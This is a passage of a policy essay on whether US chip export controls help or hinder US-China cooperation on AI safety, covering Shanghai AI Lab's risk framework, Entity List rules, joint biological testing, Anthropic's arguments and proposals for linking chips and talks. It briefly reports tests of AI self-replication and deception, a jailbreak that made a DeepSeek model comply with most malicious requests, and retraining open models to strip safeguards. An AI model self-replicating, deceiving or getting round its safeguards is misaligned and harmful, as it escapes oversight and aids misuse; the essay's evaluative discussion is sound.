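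The framework's red lines mark outcomes that nobody should tolerate, and its yellow lines give early warning of them. Developers may release a model that is below both lines, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, they should strengthen safeguards and control its release. If it is in the red zone, they should suspend development or use until they have reduced the risk.

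Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this scheme to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In one cyber test, a model had to break into a server and find hidden text. In the self-replication test, an AI agent had to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests.

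The study covered 18 models, of which eight were Chinese, nine American and one French. Thirteen were open, and the other five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Secondary accounts give different totals, perhaps because the study's table of general abilities has 21 rows. Three models appear there twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone, but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most were in the yellow zone. On biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study of the threats before drawing stronger conclusions. It did not assign a zone for collusion,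 because that risk does not depend on a model's abilities alone. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

The cyber result is out of date because the study stopped adding models on 10 July 2025, months before Claude Mythos. The categories are less dated. They are close to those Western developers use, and none concerns political content. The laboratory also ran some of its tests on Inspect, free software from the British institute, so testers in the two countries can already use the same tools without an agreement between governments.

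Other Chinese groups have since added to this work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a frontier-risk evaluation from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia have produced a second version of their framework, and in November 2026 Concordia and the developer Z.ai published a companion to it for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends more cautious thresholds before release because a developer cannot withdraw an open model or watch how people use it.

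### Two institutions on the Entity List

Washington has put two of the Chinese organisations active in safety work on the Entity List. On 16 January 2025, the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025), published the decision to add Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and several of its affiliates. The Beijing academy BAAI followed on 25 March.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), accused BAAI of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It said BAAI had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but gave no examples. BAAI urged Washington to reverse its listing and replied that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). This does not answer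 the accusation, because an institute that does both can also do defence work.

A listing is separate from the chip rules, so BAAI would stay on the list even if Washington allowed every other Chinese buyer to have H200s. BAAI's listing applies to every item subject to American export rules, including some goods made abroad, and officials will normally refuse a licence. These items can include software and technical information, so an American institute might need a licence to send BAAI an unpublished set of test questions. The officials who decide can add an organisation by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove it, so a listing is hard to undo as a gesture of goodwill.

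The listing does not forbid contact, however. American export rules don't generally apply to information that is already public, so an American researcher can read BAAI's papers, download its published models and discuss both with its staff. In 2026 FAR.AI, an American research group, hosted a workshop with Concordia in Shanghai on governing open models. Tse and colleagues thank the participants for their contributions to the November framework, which was co-written by three employees of Z.ai, by then on the Entity List for nearly two years. The workshop is easier to reconcile with the rules because the framework was meant for publication. Exchanging unpublished tests with Z.ai would raise the question of whether a license is required.

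Chip denial alone does not explain these two listings, since the official reason for BAAI's was its alleged defence work. But American officials made this hard for Chinese readers to see by announcing BAAI's listing in a press release headed *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

### Comparing two biological tests

Suppose Shanghai AI Lab and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, each have their own tests for whether a model makes it easier for someone with little training to produce a dangerous pathogen. They want to find out whether their tests would give the same result. Each step of that comparison faces different obstacles.

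| Step | Chip rules | Entity List | Security secrecy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a threat scenario | None | None for published material | Moderate: details may reveal weak defences | Both need permission to work together |
| Choose test questions | None | A listed partner may need a licence | Severe: the answers may be dangerous | Slight |
| Get access to models | None | None for published models | Severe for unreleased models | Companies or governments may refuse |
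| Run the tests | Slight, but greater if testers retrain models | Blocks most American hardware for a listed partner | Slight | Slight |
| Share results | None | Unpublished technical details may need a licence | Severe | Severe: a bad result may bring new restrictions |

The institutes would have existing joint statements to build on when choosing a scenario. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several that mention misuse, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed. But the statements name only broad kinds of danger, and a test needs a particular case, such as a biology student who runs an open model at home and asks it why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Officials could agree on that scenario without giving away secrets. They would find it harder to agree on a pathogen, because each country's choice might reveal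 to the other where its defences are weak.

Secrecy matters more once institutes choose the test questions. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures and answer questions about hazardous biology, and recorded how often they refused. An institute has good reasons to keep such material private. The answers may help an attacker, and a question that gets into a model's training data is no longer a reliable test, because the model may remember the answer.

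The institutes could share only some of their questions, but the comparison would then be less precise. A model that would answer half of a very large collection of questions correctly could easily score anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent on 40 shared questions, depending on which ones the institutes happened to pick. With 400 questions the range narrows to roughly 45 to 55 per cent, but each institute would have to reveal ten times as many questions.

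If the two sides choose an open Chinese model, both can download it. Closed models are harder to access, though Shanghai AI Lab tested five American ones in 2025, while the chip controls were in force. But a public version that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and testers need a version without safeguards to find out. They can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, but for a closed model they need the developer's help. An American company is unlikely to give a state-backed Chinese laboratory an unguarded model that might help someone build a weapon, and would presumably refuse even without the chip controls.

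Running the tests takes little compute. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary, points out that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, whereas testers don't have to train anything from scratch. A rough calculation supports this. DeepSeek-R1, one of the largest models in the Shanghai study, has 685 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 685 gigabytes, which fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight of Nvidia's original H20 chips. If testers ask 1,000 questions ten times each and the model produces 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, the total is 50 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second, the server would finish in about seven hours.

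Tests that retrain a large model to remove its safeguards need much more compute than tests that only ask it questions, and tests in which AI agents work for hours can also need a lot. China's shortage of advanced chips could make these tests slower or less frequent. But they use far less compute than training a frontier model, and a government that cared about them could set aside enough chips.

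The institutes would also have to agree on test settings, which can change the result. In the Shanghai study, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b scored 56.7 per cent on a mathematics competition with step-by-step reasoning and 20 per cent without it. If one institute tested a model with reasoning and the other without, they could easily disagree about how dangerous it was. This problem is unrelated to chip controls, and engineers could solve it quickly by exchanging configuration files.

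Chip policy could do the most harm to the sharing of results. BIS has already cited AI-assisted biological weapons as a reason for chip controls. If a Chinese institute reports that a Chinese model makes such weapons easier to develop, Washington may tighten the controls again. A cautious institute director would share only reassuring results, or none. The institutes could reduce the risk by agreeing to warn the developer first and to publish scores without the test questions. But they could hardly promise that American officials would ignore a bad result when deciding on export controls.

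Even without chip controls, secrecy about weapons would limit the comparison. The controls make it harder mainly by giving the Chinese side a reason to hide bad results. No public case shows a Chinese institute withholding a result for this reason, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

### Could safety work make Chinese models stronger?

American sceptics have the opposite worry, that sharing safety work would reveal too much to China. RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* supports some contact with Chinese experts but warns that many safety techniques also make models more capable.

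In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. They can use this method to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but also to make it follow Communist Party ideology. A developer with a good test of hacking ability can also use it to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, which aims to make them safer, has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

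The last example connects the objection to chip denial. RAND says more efficient designs help developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips. The more Washington relies on a chip shortage to hold China back, the more it loses if a safety researcher reveals how to manage with fewer chips. Export controls therefore give American officials another reason to keep safety research secret, even where no rule forbids sharing it. This supports the Chinese scholars' complaint, even though RAND does not oppose the controls in its commentary.

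RAND also worries that making AI safer might encourage China to use it in more dangerous settings. It compares AI safety to the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union but kept it from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. The worry is reasonable for military AI but less convincing for biological misuse, because a model's refusal to help terrorists doesn't make anyone more willing to rely on it in a war.

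Chinese researchers will probably discover many of the same techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect unpublished methods, but it doesn't apply to what Chinese researchers already have, such as the Inspect software or their own lists of dangerous abilities.

RAND recommends starting with less technical subjects: risk management procedures, red lines, incident reporting, and how to run a safety institute. It suggests that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. In the biological example, the institutes could discuss scenarios, thresholds and rules for handling results at little risk, while the test questions and any method for removing safeguards would need much more protection. RAND also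 reports that earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on nuclear locks, and that the lack of such contact made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. Low-risk talks may therefore be worth having even if they produce no joint test for years.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looks for suitable subjects more systematically, by comparing the risks and remedies discussed in more than 40 government policies and company documents from the two countries. Both sides were concerned about problems such as unreliable systems and too little transparency for users. These are sensible subjects for a first meeting, and discussing them would reveal little about how to build a better model. But two institutes that agreed AI should be reliable would still have to work out how to share a biological test. The comparison also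 relies on what organisations write in public, and a government may endorse transparency in a policy document while refusing to let foreigners examine its companies' models.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls of its own. Its notice (商务部, 2026) would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license a foreign organisation to use it.

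*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft restricts a large model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. The draft also prohibits exports of models trained on what China classifies as core national data. Technology that is already public is exempt, so DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download, would not be restricted. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be, because it is closed and exceeds the size threshold.

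Most simple joint tests could continue. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, that the controls would not apply when foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. An American institute could therefore send questions to a model that stayed on Chinese servers. Installing a restricted model abroad would need a licence, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. But the ministry promised automatic licences for some lower-risk cases, including work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources.

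Tests before release matter most for open models, but they are a bigger problem because the exemption for public technology does not yet apply. A Chinese company would probably need a licence to have American testers retrain an unreleased model on the testers' own computers to see how easily its safeguards could be removed. The testers could avoid this by sending questions to the model in China, but that would not usually let them alter it. A joint test would therefore face the fewest restrictions after release, when the developer could do least about a bad result.

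Cyber tests would face even tighter limits. The draft prohibits exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts technology that uses AI to find software flaws. A serious cyber evaluation has to measure both abilities, so the institutes could compare scores more easily than they could share tools. The biomedical section includes pathogen-related technology, which could affect the biological example if the test material contained listed laboratory methods. Xinhua's report doesn't make clear whether safety testing would count as joint research and qualify for an automatic licence.

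Beijing's reasons are similar to some of Washington's. The spokesperson said that terrorists or other hostile groups might obtain the malicious-code technology, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. China now restricts AI exports for safety reasons itself, so it can't easily argue that such restrictions are always a pretext. The Chinese scholars don't have to make that argument, since their complaint is about what chip denial does to cooperation. But Americans can reasonably ask whether the scholars would judge a Chinese restriction on joint testing by the same standard.

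玉渊谭天 argues that Washington discriminates between countries while Beijing regulates technologies by objective measures. This is partly fair, since the American controls of 2022 were aimed at China and the Chinese spokesperson said the draft targets no particular country. But ranking in the world's top ten reflects a model's competitive value at least as much as its danger, and the 12 solar technologies have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. An American could therefore suspect Beijing of using safety to protect its industries, just as many Chinese suspect Washington of using it to hold China back.

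The new rules have caused little visible disruption so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed their registrations within a week, then released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天. The ministry could settle most of the doubt about joint testing by adding safety evaluations to the activities that qualify for automatic licences.

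## The case that controls make safety cooperation easier

Contrary to the Chinese argument, some supporters of chip denial expect China to cooperate more on safety once the United States is further ahead. The fullest version of this case is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was in Beijing.

Anthropic worries mainly about a close race. It argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company thinks Washington could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but would have to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and punish distillation to do so. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks the prospects for them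 "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

The company also gives reasons not to rely on Chinese developers' caution. By 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had published results on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. (Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia did publish biological and chemical tests of Chinese models, but they had not developed most of those models.) US government testers found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese AI, but also to want Chinese cooperation, because weaker safeguards leave more room for improvement.

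### McGuire, Bessent and Amodei

In Mallaby's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire said that he and other Biden officials had considered managing the spread of AI jointly with China but rejected the idea as "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage, which they believed they could get and keep. They also doubted that China would negotiate in good faith, because Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

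McGuire does not oppose safety talks. Like RAND, he points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear locks despite their rivalry. He thinks China could agree, without getting chips in return, to prevent the spread of models that make biological weapons easy to build, because no government wants such models available. According to Domino Theory, he told Politico that a larger lead would let Washington develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. The Chinese scholars mean something different by cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan, for example, had said that China would not let the United States define the framework alone.

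Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a shorter version of the argument on CNBC the day Anthropic's paper came out. He doubted that the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China had America's lead. This could mean either that China talks because it is behind or that Washington would want a different conversation if it were behind. Domino Theory notes that he did not explain how much of the lead came from export controls, and that his own administration had approved limited sales of the H200 chip in January.

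Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has continued to support the controls while becoming more worried about how fast AI is advancing. In early 2025 he told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that supporting the controls and fearing a race "aren't really opposed". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democracies slow the improvement of their models together, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

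Amodei had not changed his mind by the end of November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new incident channel and described a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, three bills to tighten the controls. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that all three were likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

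A week after the essay, Amodei was willing to support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Such a freeze would need Beijing's agreement, however far ahead the United States is.

A US lead in AI may give developers time for safety work, make them less inclined to rush, and give Washington bargaining power over Beijing. Any of these could be true without the others, but all depend on the size of the lead and how much of it the controls created.

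### How big is the lead?

In May Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. Mallaby spoke of three to six months in his conversation with McGuire, who gave no figure himself. By July Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Nearly four years of controls had therefore not produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

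The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire gave the same 4 per cent figure on the podcast and called it his own estimate, so both probably come from one calculation. He added that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, under Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse in two years. But Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei supplies, because they also buy, smuggle or rent American chips.

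Supporters of the controls attribute the small gap between models largely to these other supplies. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. McGuire admitted that nothing in American law stopped DeepSeek from training a model entirely on an American company's cloud. In June Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology seemed to have reached China. In their view, Washington has never properly tried to deny China chips, and stricter controls would work better. The limits on remote access that BIS issued in November will test part of that idea.

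Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip, in which case stricter controls would achieve less than hoped. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to find more efficient methods, and that even distillation requires a minimum amount. McGuire argues that the controls constrain China more as training runs grow. He thinks it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China will not have enough compute to complete even one frontier training run in a reasonable time. Events could soon prove this forecast wrong. He concedes that distillation works against the forecast, since a follower learns more by copying a better model. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief that Washington can "lock in" its advantage.

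The controls almost certainly slow Chinese developers somewhat. Executives at leading Chinese companies name scarce compute as a main constraint, and Chinese buyers have been paying about three times the earlier price for H200 servers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* calls the controls "critical" to preserving the American advantage, but that description does not quantify their effect in months. Measuring the effect would require knowing how large the American lead would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. If the lead is five months and would otherwise have been three, the controls added two months.

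### Time for safety work

The best evidence that a lead of a few months can reduce risk comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic reports that Mozilla used the model to help fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had released an equally skilled open model that week, attackers could have used it to look for the same bugs while Mozilla was still fixing them.

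Amodei's larger claim is that alignment researchers, who try to make models do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong if they had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that matter, whereas current models do show them. His claim is plausible and he is well placed to judge, but it is still a judgement, and his company would gain if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

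Tighter controls may also not give a leading American company more time for safety testing, because it can pause without being overtaken only for as long as it leads its nearest rival, which is usually American too. Suppose two American developers are one month apart and the best Chinese developer is six months behind the leader. The leader can safely pause for one month, even if tighter controls push the Chinese developer back to 18 months. But if the two American developers slow down together, they can do so for up to six months before the tighter controls and up to 18 after them.

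So chip denial gives little extra time for safety unless American companies coordinate. Amodei's plan includes such coordination, though he admits that some forms of it are legally difficult without government help. Within a day of his September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up a quarter of a six-month lead or half of a three-month one. The Trump administration, however, had rejected slowing down.

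### Pressure to rush

Anthropic reasonably fears that a close race makes governments reluctant to restrain their own companies, but events in 2026 fit that fear poorly. That June, as Parekh recounts, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Chinese developers were only months behind at the time. Fear of China did not prevent the interruption, though it may have shortened it.

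Being ahead did not make Washington cautious either. *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) reports that in September Trump played down calls to regulate AI while asserting that America led China. A government that feels comfortably ahead can use its lead to work on safety or conclude that its current approach is working.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he quotes a theoretical paper on AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. They found that when teams keep information private, adding more teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at high levels. Although this shows that the obvious assumption about races can be wrong, it supports Ding's objection less than he suggests, because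 it concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the leader's advantage.

Anthropic's argument is also mostly about the leading country. A Chinese developer that is 18 months behind and short of chips may have more reason than before to skip safety tests, since testing uses chips and delays release. Anthropic does not explain why such a company would become more careful. A longer lead would delay the company's development of dangerous models, and because many of the best open models are Chinese, that delay could matter a good deal for biological misuse and cyberattacks. McGuire defends the controls partly on this ground, but the delay he describes gives more time to prepare for a carelessly developed model without reducing the pressure on its developer.

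### Bargaining power and Triolo's reply

Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. With that many demands, Washington might not use its leverage on safety. It also needs something to offer or threaten. If the chip controls have to stay whatever China does, Washington cannot offer to relax them. It could offer other things, such as early warning of security flaws that American models find, but Anthropic does not say what it has in mind. Sebastian Mallaby would negotiate over the chips themselves.

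If American developers use half a year of their lead over China for testing, the United States has that much less of a lead to bargain with.

The diplomatic record doesn't clearly support the argument that a bigger American lead makes cooperation easier. Amodei told Schneider that before DeepSeek's rise only American companies could build models at or near the frontier. The lead was therefore probably larger when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that meeting achieved almost nothing. By September 2026 the lead was a matter of months, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Mythos complicates the comparison, because this sudden display of American ability may have made Beijing keener to talk, much as Bessent's remark implies. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side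 had brought out a Gatling gun. Mythos also frightened American officials, who had their own reasons to want a meeting.

McGuire's account of Chinese thinking counts against his own case. If officials in Beijing believe that Americans use arms control to keep rivals down, they will be most suspicious of limits proposed by a United States that is 18 months ahead, because such limits would keep China in second place. He noted on the podcast that China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. By then it had had nuclear weapons for 28 years. One case proves little, but this one suggests that China accepts rules once it feels secure.

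In the most direct reply to Anthropic, Paul Triolo wrote that its paper does not explain how deeper safety engagement could survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial". He is right that the explanation is missing. Anthropic describes a world in which the United States is far ahead and China cooperates, but says little about how China would behave while Washington tightened the controls to get there.

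Triolo also predicted that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue harder. Beijing did take offence. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that China rebuked the company again at the end of August while setting terms for the coming AI talks. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry objected again after Amodei's September essay. The New York talks went ahead eight days after the essay.

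This is only a weak test of Triolo's prediction, because a company's essay offends less than a government's rule and a dialogue can get harder without being cancelled. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, called Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei wants China's help to slow AI worldwide while trying to hold China back. Cold War arms control showed that the two aims are compatible, but Amodei still has to explain why China would agree to freeze its models while it is behind and cut off from the best chips.

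Ding writes that tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation", especially if governments later want to use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile and objects mainly that Anthropic doesn't mention the trade-off.

### A break-even rule

The last premise of the Chinese scholars' argument is that export controls raise catastrophic risk more by damaging cooperation than they lower it by gaining time. Simple arithmetic shows when this would be true.

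Let *G* be the gain from the lead, meaning the number of percentage points by which the controls lower the chance of a catastrophe by slowing China. Let *V* be the value of cooperation, the number of points by which it would lower that chance if it happened. The chance of getting cooperation is *p₀* without the controls and *p₁* with them. The controls then reduce risk on balance if

*G* > (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *V*

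If *G* were 2 points and *V* were 10, to use invented figures, the controls would do more harm than good once they cut the chance of cooperation by more than 20 percentage points (2 ÷ 10).

| Chance of cooperation without controls | Chance with controls | Effect of the lead on risk | Effect of changed cooperation on risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 50% | 30% | −2 | +2 | 0 |
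| 50% | 20% | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 50% | 60% | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 10% | 0% | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The fourth row shows the case Anthropic describes, in which a lead makes China more willing to cooperate. The controls then involve no tradeoff, and they would lower risk by a point even if American companies wasted the whole lead.

The last row is closer to McGuire's view in 2022, when he saw "no chance" of China accepting joint control. If cooperation was unlikely anyway, the controls could not have lowered the chance of it by much. With these figures, the controls cannot do more harm than good if the original chance of cooperation was below 20 per cent. So much of the disagreement between McGuire and the Chinese scholars is about what China would have done without the controls, which cannot be observed.

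Forms of cooperation differ in how much they are worth and in how much controls affect them. Suppose an incident channel is worth 1 point, joint testing 3 and a verified global freeze 20, and that their benefits add up. If tighter controls cut the chance of the channel by 10 percentage points, of joint testing by 30 and of the freeze by 5, the expected losses are 0.1, 0.9 and 1 point, which together cancel the gain of 2. Half of the total loss comes from making an already unlikely freeze slightly less likely. Someone who thinks a freeze is impossible can ignore that half, but Amodei can't easily do so because he has named a verified freeze as the one pause he would support.

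*G* is no easier to estimate. It depends on how many months the controls add to the lead, how many of those months developers use for safety, and how much each month used lowers the risk. If the controls add six months, developers use two, and each of those two lowers the risk by 1 point, *G* is 2 points. If developers use none, *G* is zero, apart from any benefit of keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer. There are estimates of chip output and of the gap between models, but nobody has measured any of these three quantities. Nobody has measured the value of cooperation or the effect of the controls on its likelihood either.

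The case also depends on how soon AI will change the balance of power. Amodei expects the measures he proposed in September to widen the lead over the next three to five years, which he considers decisive. Ding thinks the change may take a decade or more, and that the drawbacks of the controls matter more over that long a period because they may encourage China to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict. AI progress in 2026 makes the shorter period look more likely than it did when Ding wrote. Amodei reported that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was now helping to build the next generation of models. Faster progress increases the value of each month of lead, but also of a working agreement with China.

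Congress faces a narrower question when it votes on the three chip bills, because no vote can quickly undo any harm that the 2022 controls did to Chinese trust. For a new restriction, *G* includes only the additional months it would gain, and the loss includes only the additional cooperation it would prevent. A legislator could therefore consistently oppose lifting the original controls while believing they made the world less safe, or oppose tightening them while believing they made it safer.

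## Proposals for combining chip controls with safety talks

American officials must decide what to do about chip controls whenever they prepare to discuss AI safety with China, though nobody has measured whether the controls raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. Commentators in both countries have proposed four ways to handle the controls and the talks together.

| Proposal | What Washington would do | What Beijing would do | Main assumption | How it could fail |
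|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Loosen controls in return for a safety pact | Accept safety rules, including limits on open models | China wants the chips enough to pay for them | China takes the chips and does the minimum |
| Separation | Keep its controls but leave them off the agenda | Discuss risks without asking for chips | Officials can cooperate on safety while they fight over chips | Resentment reaches the specialists anyway |
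| Timing | Issue no new restrictions just before a meeting | Show the same restraint | A rule does more harm if it comes just before talks | Frequent meetings block every new rule |
| Substitution | Refuse to sell chips but rent out computing power under supervision | Let its companies depend on servers that Washington can switch off | Cloud providers can recognise dangerous work | Beijing refuses the dependence, or customers hide who they are |

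### Trading chips for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby supported the chip controls at first. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that an eight-day book tour of China had changed his view of what Beijing might agree to. In about 30 conversations about AI there, people repeatedly raised safety before he did. He is cautious about how much this shows. His translator warned him that it was an elite conversation and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development.

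Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally. He wants an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the US and Chinese governments review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither lets companies publish the weights. He argues that other countries would have to go along because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He considers loosening or removing the chip controls "a trade worth considering" if it would secure such an agreement. Talks could begin with the controls still in place.

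He is willing to consider the trade because he worries more about criminals and terrorists using a downloaded model than about the Chinese government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he says that slightly more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilising. Someone who holds the opposite view will think the trade gives up far too much.

How much Washington should concede also depends on what China would do without a deal. The Wire China's interviewer asked whether talks were necessary if Beijing was likely to restrict its most dangerous models on its own. Mallaby replied that China might restrict them at home and still let companies export open versions that could disrupt Western networks. That is a fair answer, but it means Washington's concessions would secure only the part of the pact that China would not have adopted anyway.

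Suppose, for illustration, that the pact would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points and loosening the controls would raise it by 2. To avoid raising the overall risk, the trade would have to make China at least 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the pact's restrictions (2 ÷ 5). If there were already a 30 per cent chance that China would adopt them, the trade would have to raise that to at least 70 per cent. This is why Washington could end up worse off if China only partly kept its promise.

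Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, which itself takes no position on policy, reject linking chip controls to safety talks. Singer wrote on the eve of the May summit that Washington should turn down any deal of "chips for safety", as it had in 2024, but he did not explain why at length. Two months later, his colleague Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that AI safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, so only people who want to solve it will make progress. In Sheehan's view, safety work done as "a half-hearted concession" to another country will fail, and the Americans should walk away if that is all Chinese officials have in mind.

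This objection is strong for work that requires judgement, such as safety testing. A laboratory that tests its models only because Washington insisted can choose easy questions, and outsiders may never notice. The objection is weaker for Mallaby's main demand, since anyone can see whether a company has put a powerful model online for download, and even a reluctant government can keep a promise to limit such releases. But Washington would have to accept the same limit, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models.

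Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a different problem when he debated Mallaby. Negotiators of the nuclear treaty knew what a weapon was, but the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work. Negotiators of an AI pact would have to define which models are too dangerous to publish, and revise that definition as testers found new abilities.

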